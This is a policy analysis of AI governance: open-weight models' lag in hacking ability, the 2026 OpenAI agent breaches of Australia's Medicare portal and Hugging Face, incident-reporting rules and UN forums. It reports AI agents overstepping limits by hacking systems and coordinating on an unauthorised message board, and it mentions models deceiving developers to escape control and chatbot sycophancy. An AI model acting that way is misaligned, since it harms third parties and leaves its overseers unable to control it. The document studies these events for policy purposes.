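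Open-weight models lag closed ones in general ability by only a few months. Epoch AI found that the gap between the most capable open-weight models and the closed frontier had averaged four months since January 2026, and yaroslavvb calculated 3.4 months in June with a different index.

Hacking is a better test for a restrictive regime, because it is one of the abilities governments most want to restrict. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February 2026. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far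 as a closed model from November 2025. The institute put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

The testers consider the network result weaker evidence because they have fewer simulated networks than short tasks. They also warn that their finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

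Later tests suggest the lag has stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best publicly available closed model.

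The general figures may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train for. It finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true general lag could be nearer eight months than four. This correction probably does not apply to the British figures, which come from the institute's own tasks.

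Kimi K3's uneven results may point to another way of denying technology. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned a lot about programming from Fable's answers but little about breaking into computers. If that explains the results, a developer can slow its imitators in a dangerous field by blocking questions about it. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking skills, and the test scores don't show which explanation is right.

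The lag hardly matters for ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted a year earlier that if open models were good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states would have less need for restricted chips, and those who control the chips would have less to offer or withhold.

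### What denial would buy

Suppose in January 2027 an American company trains a model that can break into a typical hospital network without help, and the government limits access to vetted customers. If the British estimate still holds, an open-weight model with the same skill would appear between May and August. A criminal group in any country could then run it on rented servers and strip out its safeguards, which UK AISI found easy to do with recent open models. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. On that pattern, a model with that skill would run on a good home computer by January 2028.

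Denial would thus have given the hospital four to seven months. A hospital that knows what is coming can use this gap, which UK AISI calls preparation time, to update its software, separate its patient records from its office network and practise working without computers for a day. But it can do little about scanners that run on software nobody updates any more. A critic of open models quoted in The Next Web points out that a hospital cannot adapt in a week the way a ransomware gang does.

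Even users who install security updates promptly may be attacked before a fix reaches them. Firefox's developers publish fixes for the browser before shipping them to users, so attackers can use a published fix to find the vulnerability it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

The preparation time also depends on who has access to the restricted model. If only American companies and their closest partners do, a hospital in Lomé or Jakarta is warned of the danger but can't use the model to prepare for it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2. An outsider waiting for permission to use a closed model might have fared worse.

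AI is harder to contain than the bomb was. The Soviet Union took four years to follow the first American nuclear test with its own, even with spies inside the American programme, and most states never followed at all. With open-weight models, a state can get the technology for free after a few months, without building anything itself.

Countries without their own laboratories can get advanced models within months because Chinese companies publish theirs, so the length of the lag depends partly on policy. In August, Beijing was reported to be considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, but a ban could only make it illegal for people in the United States to download them, and the files would remain on the internet. If Beijing did stop publication, the lag could grow from months to years. The United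 States and China would then both be withholding the technology without needing a treaty, much as the two superpowers once withheld nuclear technology.

### What would settle the question

The newest models need large, conspicuous data centres and chips that few companies can make, and UK AISI has found a closed model in the lead in every round of hacking tests since 2023. An agreement among the governments that control those chips and companies could probably keep the most dangerous abilities in a few hands for about half a year. Nothing observed so far suggests that it could keep them from outsiders for a decade. Methods improve, model files spread, and companies have found ways to use chips they were not supposed to have.

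Export controls have not yet been properly tested, however. The lag on hacking shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but this may not mean that the controls failed, because Chinese companies could still rent the chips that they could not buy. The November rule makes renting abroad much harder, and the first models it will affect are those that Chinese developers start training after February 2027. If their lag grows towards a year or more, chips are a better equivalent of uranium than the critics think. If it stays at four to seven months and Washington enforces the rule, the case for containing AI through chips will be much weaker.

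DeepSeek's next model, V5, will provide a second test. The company plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027. If V5 trails the frontier by only a few months, it would show that China can compete without American chips. But Singh also reports that other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software for training, so they might not quickly repeat DeepSeek's success.

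The earliest test of whether AI can be contained may be how long open models take to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Andrew Strait of UK AISI estimated that open models were five to seven months behind the frontier. On that estimate, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between September and November. In mid-October, the strongest open model on Epoch's hacking index was still GLM-5.3, which had come out by August. If Epoch measures that model's lag of six to seven months from its release, it matched a closed model from February at the latest, two months before Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. Each further month without a match would suggest that large leaps are harder to copy than small steps, and that denying access causes the longest delays for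 the abilities that frighten governments most.

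## Whether states left out create safety and security gaps

Between 83 and 97 states take part in none of the AI initiatives counted above. Supporters of a universal forum think this endangers everyone, including the states that take part. Oweke expects the patchwork of national rules to increase the risk of harm across borders. The supporters' claim involves four dangers. Companies could move their work to countries with weak rules. A foreign AI system could harm a country without that country ever hearing about it. Most governments cannot test the AI systems their people use. Governments define AI incidents differently, so the whole pattern may go unseen.

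Events in 2025 and 2026 showed that governments have no right to a warning and that their definitions miss serious cases. It is also well documented that most governments cannot test AI, but it is only plausible so far that this causes harm. There is hardly any evidence that developers move to escape safety rules.

### Moving to where the rules are weak

Tanner and colleagues report that at the Geneva Dialogue in July, the EU warned of a race to the bottom, as the Advisory Body had in 2024. In such a race, developers would move to lenient countries, and stricter governments would relax their rules to stop them leaving.

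There is no public record of a leading AI developer moving its training to avoid a safety rule. Most leading developers are based in the United States, where they have little reason to try because the rules are already lenient and include no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A company that left California for a country outside all the AI initiatives would lose staff, electricity and chips and gain very little freedom.

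Rules do affect where companies build data centres, as the centres built in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers show. But those companies were getting round an export control, and Singapore, one of the main destinations, was a founding member of Pax Silica, so the loophole was not limited to non-members.

Companies also bargain over where they will build. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry that Australia would need to change its copyright law to encourage investment in data centres and training there. The government is trying to regulate AI without deterring that investment, and HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* suggests that threatening executives with prison could deter companies. This is the pressure that universalists describe,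 although the companies asked for changes to copyright law and said they would welcome a duty to report incidents. Australia's cybersecurity agencies, by contrast, see hosting as a way for the government to gain "access and influence", and want frontier companies to train models in Australia for that reason.

National law can deal with much of this danger if it applies to products sold in a country wherever they were made, as the EU's AI Act does. A country with a small market has less leverage because companies can stay away, so it would do better to write rules with its neighbours. A universal forum could help governments compare the terms they offer developers, but the Global Dialogue cannot stop any of them from offering easier ones.

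Laws that regulate sales do not cover what a company does with a model before selling it. The model in the best-documented cross-border incident of 2026 was not on sale anywhere.

### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal OpenAI test. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The Australian government called the direct impact minor.

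In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 55 |
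| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute hear of it | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 98 |

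The breach happened early on 19 June in Australian time, which would make each count a day shorter. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August.

For about 55 of the 84 days, nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done. For the other 29, the company knew but did not tell Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told the inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

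OpenAI had no clear duty to tell Australia about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It is less certain whether the breach was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the breach broke no current law, but also that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

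Several existing or proposed rules might have brought the news sooner. The EU's AI Act gives companies at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died and 2 in the most urgent cases, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*. A company may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make developers report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. In October 2026 the White House called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no details of how it would check compliance or punish violations. OpenAI has also promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore, according to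 The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

| Rule | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? | When OpenAI would have had to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market that cause serious harm | 27 August, to an EU country's authority |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because most of its triggers require deaths, injuries or damage | No report due |
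| The 24-hour proposal | Probably | 13 August, to a government agency |
| White House demand | Perhaps | No published deadline |
| Australia's planned law | Very likely | Not yet decided |
| OpenAI's promise to Singapore | Yes, if the portal had been in Singapore | Once OpenAI was "confident" of the facts |

Even under the strictest of these deadlines, the news would have come on day 56, because the clock starts only when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI could have shortened the first 55 days only by watching its own agents more closely. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, thought the most important lesson was that one of the best-resourced AI laboratories could not see in real time what its agent was doing to somebody else's system. The Australian government is considering a duty to maintain security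 controls at every stage of development, which would address this problem, but enforcing it would mean checking work done in San Francisco.

The review that Australian ministers accepted asks the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents, although ministers have presented the duty as settled. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows such incidents, quotes this recommendation, the third of 18. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not notify the government "rapidly", but nobody has yet said how many days that allows.

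Australia is a poor example of a state left out. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and signed the middle powers' Call. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company's email arrived. None of these connections produced a warning. The email went to a public mailbox for security tip-offs, where it sat for almost 36 hours, and Australia's safety institute learned of it nine days after it arrived.

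Australia's standing helped it afterwards. Albanese complained to Altman directly, OpenAI published an apology, and Kwon flew to Sydney to answer questions. A government with a small market and no safety institute could not count on that response, and it might also lack staff who could confirm the weakness in five days, as Services Australia did. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and lets each decide whether to be named. There is no public list of their countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether poorer governments learned as much as Australia did.

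### The breach at Hugging Face

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face did notice when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own.

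The attack on Hugging Face was much easier to see, since nearly 700 agents took part, while only one reached the Medicare portal. Hugging Face is also a technology company with its own security engineers, while the portal was an old system that the Australian government now wants to replace. OpenAI still learned of both breaches late. In July it found out after the victim had gone public.

OpenAI found the June breach in Australia only because it searched its records for similar behaviour after the July attack came to light. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, with AI models flagging material for people to examine. Australia's warning therefore depended partly on a private company in another country being alert.

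No body had the job of sending governments a general warning. One sent on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its agents, would have come 52 days before the email to Services Australia. OpenAI did not yet know about the Medicare portal, so the warning could not have named it, but it could have included a request for every government to check its public websites for unusual visits since the spring. That check might have failed in Australia, where staff would have needed to know what to look for.

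### The comparison with disease

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) argues that governments have copied the wrong precedent, the Cold War hotline. The hotline suited weapons that a handful of states kept in known places under a chain of command, but most AI risk does not fit that description. For pathogens, governments have the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak.

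The Regulations bind 196 states. They take effect automatically for every state that does not object by a deadline, so the WHO did not have to wait for each parliament to ratify them. Each state keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When health officials hear of a worrying outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it and, if it meets the criteria, another 24 to notify the WHO. A single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza always meets them. Officials must report any other event if at least two of these are true: its impact is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade.

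The Medicare breach would probably have qualified under those four questions. Its impact was minor, and no country was going to close its border over it. But it was unusual: Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It could also recur abroad, as the notices to more than 100 organisations later confirmed.

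The comparison with the health rules is weaker on how governments learn of an incident. A disease makes people ill where they live, so the affected country usually has the first evidence. In the Australian case, a company in San Francisco had the evidence in its records. Chatham House points out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems do and how they fail. Under a copy of the health rules, the United States would have a duty to notify Australia, but it cannot pass on information that its companies do not have to report. An international duty would therefore also require an American law that makes companies report, or a rule that binds developers directly.

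The health rules also depend on governments being willing to report bad news. In December 2019 the WHO learned of the first Covid-19 cases from a notice on a Wuhan city website. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa. Governments and companies have similar reasons to keep quiet about AI incidents. In September the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, and the public heard of it two weeks after the agency did. The Australian review suggests protecting companies that report promptly.

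Much of the delay inside Australia could have been avoided cheaply. If OpenAI had been able to write to an AI contact office modelled on those for health, the signals agency and the safety institute might have heard on 10 September instead of five and nine days later. A universal forum is well suited to compiling a list of such offices, because the list cannot be used to reach a government that is missing from it. UN members already keep a similar list for cyberattacks.

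Chatham House thinks the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could go further and write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. It expects meetings of all states to be too slow in an emergency, and would rather base rapid-response teams in the network of safety institutes. This division of work seems right, but most states have no institute in the network, so somebody would have to pass the teams' findings on to them. The WHO does that for disease, with a permanent staff and a budget that the UN's digital office does not have. The WHO's health rules are also losing some of their reach, since the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, rejected the latest amendments in July 2025.

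### Systems that most governments cannot test

A health ministry that buys an AI system usually has to trust what the developer says about it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American government's testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Britain has its own arrangements, but few other governments can examine a model before its release.

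Even a rich government with its own safety institute can lack priority access to unreleased models. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore in October 2026 that covers technical exchanges on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents, but The Straits Times reports that it does not include such access.

Governments can test an open-weight model once it is published. Yang reports that in September 2026, Chinese models handled about two-thirds of the traffic from what OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models, calls the global South. Many of these models are open-weight, so a ministry in Lomé could in principle examine one far more closely than a closed American model. The ministry would still need chips and people who know how to run the tests.

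It is difficult to find an incident in 2025 or 2026 that a government would have prevented by running its own tests. Australia has a safety institute, but it could not have tested a model that OpenAI was using internally. Testing by more governments might do most good in languages that developers neglect, a need that Costa Rica's plan recognises. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English might answer them in Ewe, and people in Togo are likely to notice before an institute in London does. This is a sound reason to expect harm, but nobody has yet shown how much there is.

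The quickest remedy would be for the existing institutes to share more of their results. A small agreement could do this if its members also sent the findings to non-members. The UN could then ask governments which languages and uses the institutes had missed. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Testing serves both priorities, because a government that can examine a model is better able to protect its people from it.

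### What counts as an incident

Even with a duty to report and an office to receive the reports, someone has to decide which events qualify. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response, tests it on ten incidents, and compares it with the definitions in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

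The first step in their procedure is to check whether AI contributed to the event and whether the law excludes it, as with military uses. The next is to check for three dangers that should prompt an alert before anyone is hurt: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other events, the criteria are whether several share a cause, how serious the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be undone. A near miss can also lead to an alert if it exposes a weakness that others share.

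The three early triggers are modelled on the health rules' list of diseases that always count. Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The EU's definition, which the European Commission (2025) quoted in draft guidelines, covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, among other things. California's SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death, injury or damage, by which time the thief may be hard to find. Gomez and colleagues found just one trigger in SB 53 that works without confirmed harm, for a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls.

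The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside both laws, because nobody died, no critical service stopped, and the model was not a product. Under the procedure that Gomez and colleagues propose, the loss of developer control should have triggered an immediate international response. But when they tested the procedure on an autonomous agent that acted against its developer's intentions, it produced only an alert, so the response to the Medicare breach might have been no stronger.

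Harm that builds up from many small events is even harder to address. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual or otherwise intimate images an hour. One such image would rank as moderate on the severity scale, but millions would rank as severe. SB 53 has no rule for adding related incidents together, unlike the EU's rules for digital risks in finance. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, made a related criticism of the EU's draft guidelines, which assume that one system causes one event. They cite German fuel stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any agreement to do so.

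When countries set different thresholds for reporting AI incidents, each may file a complete set of reports by its own standard while nobody notices that the cases are connected. After the Hugging Face attack, only OpenAI was able to connect the OpenAI cases. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) describes influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence services and journalists. People in countries outside the AI initiatives can therefore hold evidence that neither the companies nor the safety institutes have.

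A universal forum has an advantage here, because a shared definition becomes more useful with each government that adopts it. Costa Rica's plan already provides for such a definition. Governments need not all write the first draft together. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting where experts discussed building on the OECD's existing work on monitoring incidents. But Australia would not have learned anything in August from a shared definition without a duty to report.

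### A few companies in two countries

The best objection to universal forums is that the gravest risks come from a few companies in the United States and China, countries that already attend the main international forums. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and Anthropic has reported that its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during security tests. No state outside the AI initiatives contributed to these incidents, so giving a state such as Togo a seat would not have made OpenAI's tests safer.

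The objection is right that, in the incidents documented so far, the states left out did not create the gaps, though they may suffer from them. American rules let a company test a powerful agent without monitoring it closely enough, and did not require the company to warn a foreign government afterwards. China and the United States could attend every meeting of a universal forum without changing those rules.

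But people outside the two countries also need the warning, because an AI agent with internet access can reach government websites in any country. A notification rule would bind perhaps ten developers, but its benefits would depend on how many governments could receive and understand the notifications. Universal membership is therefore well suited to spreading warnings, even though it is a poor way to limit the most dangerous AI development.

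States left out of AI initiatives could become a larger source of danger as open-weight models catch up in hacking. Criminals could run such a model from any country whose police cannot or will not stop them. Ransomware gangs have long operated from such countries, often from Russia, which has a seat at the UN and was a founding member of WAICO. A government's willingness to act has mattered more than which international bodies it belongs to. There is no good evidence yet that any gang has chosen a country because it is outside the AI initiatives, although weak policing might well attract one.

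The United States has not required its companies to warn foreign governments, so governments with large markets are likely to act first. Australia plans a law, and Singapore is considering whether to set a deadline. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters in October that governments should choose their own deadlines but that common standards would benefit the world. He said some governments want a thorough analysis before they are told anything, while others want to know at once. A company that faces dozens of different deadlines and forms after one incident has reason to want a single procedure. A handful of governments could write one, but it would spare companies most of that trouble only if nearly all the others accepted it.

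## What a forum of all states has been able to agree

A single procedure for reporting AI incidents would need nearly every government to accept it, and the UN is the only place where nearly every government discusses AI. Since August 2025 its member states have created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue, met once in Geneva and voted on a few texts. This record is short, but it allows a first check of the main worry about a forum of 193 states, which is that they can agree only on what nobody objects to.

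### The Geneva summary

The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. It reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives higher figures of 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Even by the summary's count, almost twice as many countries went to Geneva as endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, though attending commits a government to less than endorsing a declaration does.

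The co-chairs had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the most, according to the Global Network Initiative. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

López and Tammsaar saw views converging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

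- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access;
- gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential;
- respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle";
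- nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring people together.

The governments' ranking evidently prevailed. The first two areas are mostly about development. None of the four areas mentions testing models, reporting incidents or keeping control of AI agents, although one of the four thematic sessions was about safety.

The list also adds little to what the General Assembly had already agreed. The clearest addition in 2026 is the special mention of children. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus, from an American draft. That resolution covered the gaps between rich and poor countries, and it was firmer on human rights than the Geneva summary. It said that states must respect, protect and promote these rights throughout the life of an AI system, and called on them to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights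 law. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so its softer wording is not good evidence that they have retreated. López and Tammsaar based it on what they had heard from 163 delegations, and they had good reason to choose words that none of them would dispute.

They also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", that is, on what to govern, in what order and through which bodies.

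Three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! looked for the disagreement in the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The scholars conclude that an approach based on human rights divides states. But leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence that a government would refuse to sign an agreement that includes them. Japan, for example, has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and presumably does not oppose them.

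The scholars are more convincing about what the forum could deliver, which they think is access to AI, together with each country's ability to set conditions on that access. The subject fits the UN's work on development and came up repeatedly. In his opening speech, António Guterres said he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. He also said that more than 20 states had nominated centres to a UN-supported network for building AI skills, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The Advisory Body had proposed both the fund and the network in 2024, but the Assembly left them out when it created the Dialogue. Guterres has been putting the network together by invitation, which doesn't require agreement among 193 governments.

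He also asked companies to accept three child safety rules for any system that a child can reach: test it for children's safety under independent oversight, never let it make sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human. Companies can start such a pledge without governments, but then no government has to enforce it.

### What Geneva left out

The General Assembly had excluded military AI from the Dialogue, but Guterres raised it. He said AI crosses the line between civilian and military use, and he called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack their targets without human control.

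Other omissions did not follow from the mandate. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They wanted to prohibit biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence include no prohibitions. A ban on biometric mass surveillance was never likely to pass, because several governments use such tools. The lack of a ban on AI that worsens chemical and other weapons threats is more surprising, since it is hard to think of a government that would publicly defend using AI to help terrorists make a nerve agent.

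The Global Network Initiative's assessment, by Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the Digital Futures Lab, also found that participants seldom said who was responsible for the harms they described. Delegates spoke of the concentration of power without discussing what particular companies had done or which governments had deployed harmful systems. Diplomats usually avoid accusing one another by name at a first meeting, which probably helped keep 163 delegations at the meeting. But it doesn't help a regulator work out which developer to question.

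### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Its 40 members covered seven domains, from the direction of AI science to child safety. Tanner and colleagues pick out two findings that go well beyond development. The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The Panel also documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

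The report argues that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is about as close to advice as the Panel's mandate allows. Its co-chairs, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. At the Brookings meeting on 23 July, participants credited the report with giving the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence, published two months later, hardly reflect that diagnosis.

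The Panel's membership had already divided the Assembly slightly. In February the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the appointments, and 72 states did not vote. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass by consensus.

Criticism also came from Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues, who wrote in the title of an 8 July article in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she might have been expected to support it. The Panel's defenders can point to its rules on members' nationalities, employers and interests, but these cannot show how the members chose or weighed studies. Rounds of outside review would show this, but a yearly report leaves less time for them than the IPCC has.

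Better evidence arrived in September, when the Panel published a short brief on AI agents that act against instructions. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the brief described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The choice of example suggests that the Panel is willing to offend the industry, and naming the company answers part of Aneja and Gupta's complaint. The brief came out within ten weeks of the attack, which suggests that short briefs can keep up with events in a way that annual reports can't.

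### How Washington and Beijing behaved

More than 60 governments sent a minister to Geneva. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Aneja and Gupta's reference to the "absence" of the United States is not quite accurate, but an adviser cannot commit a government to much.

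In September, Washington sent Strickland's superior, Michael Kratsios, to New York, where he told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Trump administration attends international talks on AI, but objects when they begin to look like a step toward global governance. That makes the New York Dialogue awkward, because its co-chairs have orders to reach common understandings.

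China takes the opposite position at the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that governments should set limits on AI and cooperate closely on safety. According to the Russian site CNews, he said certain major powers resist global governance to keep their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Beijing is also in the larger camp on most AI votes, which gives it an interest in a body where each state has one vote.

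The United States and China have behaved alike on military AI. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. According to a Reuters report in Asia Financial, 35 of them signed its declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but neither power did. The 20 principles in the non-binding declaration affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and ask states to share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security".

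About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a vaguer "blueprint for action" at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. Delegates in Spain partly blamed the fall in endorsements on tension between Washington and its European allies. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants everyone to show restraint but fears being the only one to do so.

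The summit was not a UN meeting, and fewer than half of the world's governments attended. Yet it lost signatures as its text became more specific, which is what critics predict for a forum of all states. A smaller group avoids this problem only if its members want the same thing, and on military AI the two strongest powers currently don't want to be bound.

UN talks on weapons that use AI are going no faster. In November, diplomats postponed until 2028 a discussion of how to regulate these weapons, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. The site also reports Moscow's view that military AI needs no further restrictions.

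### Two chief executives at the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations mentioned it. Guterres asked in his speech for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel.

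On 23 September two of the companies' leaders attended a ministerial meeting of the Security Council, its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. It argued that the Council, which is responsible for peace and security, should be involved because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach in the same city that day.

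Bengio spoke alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each wanted.

| Speaker | Danger he stressed | Request to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
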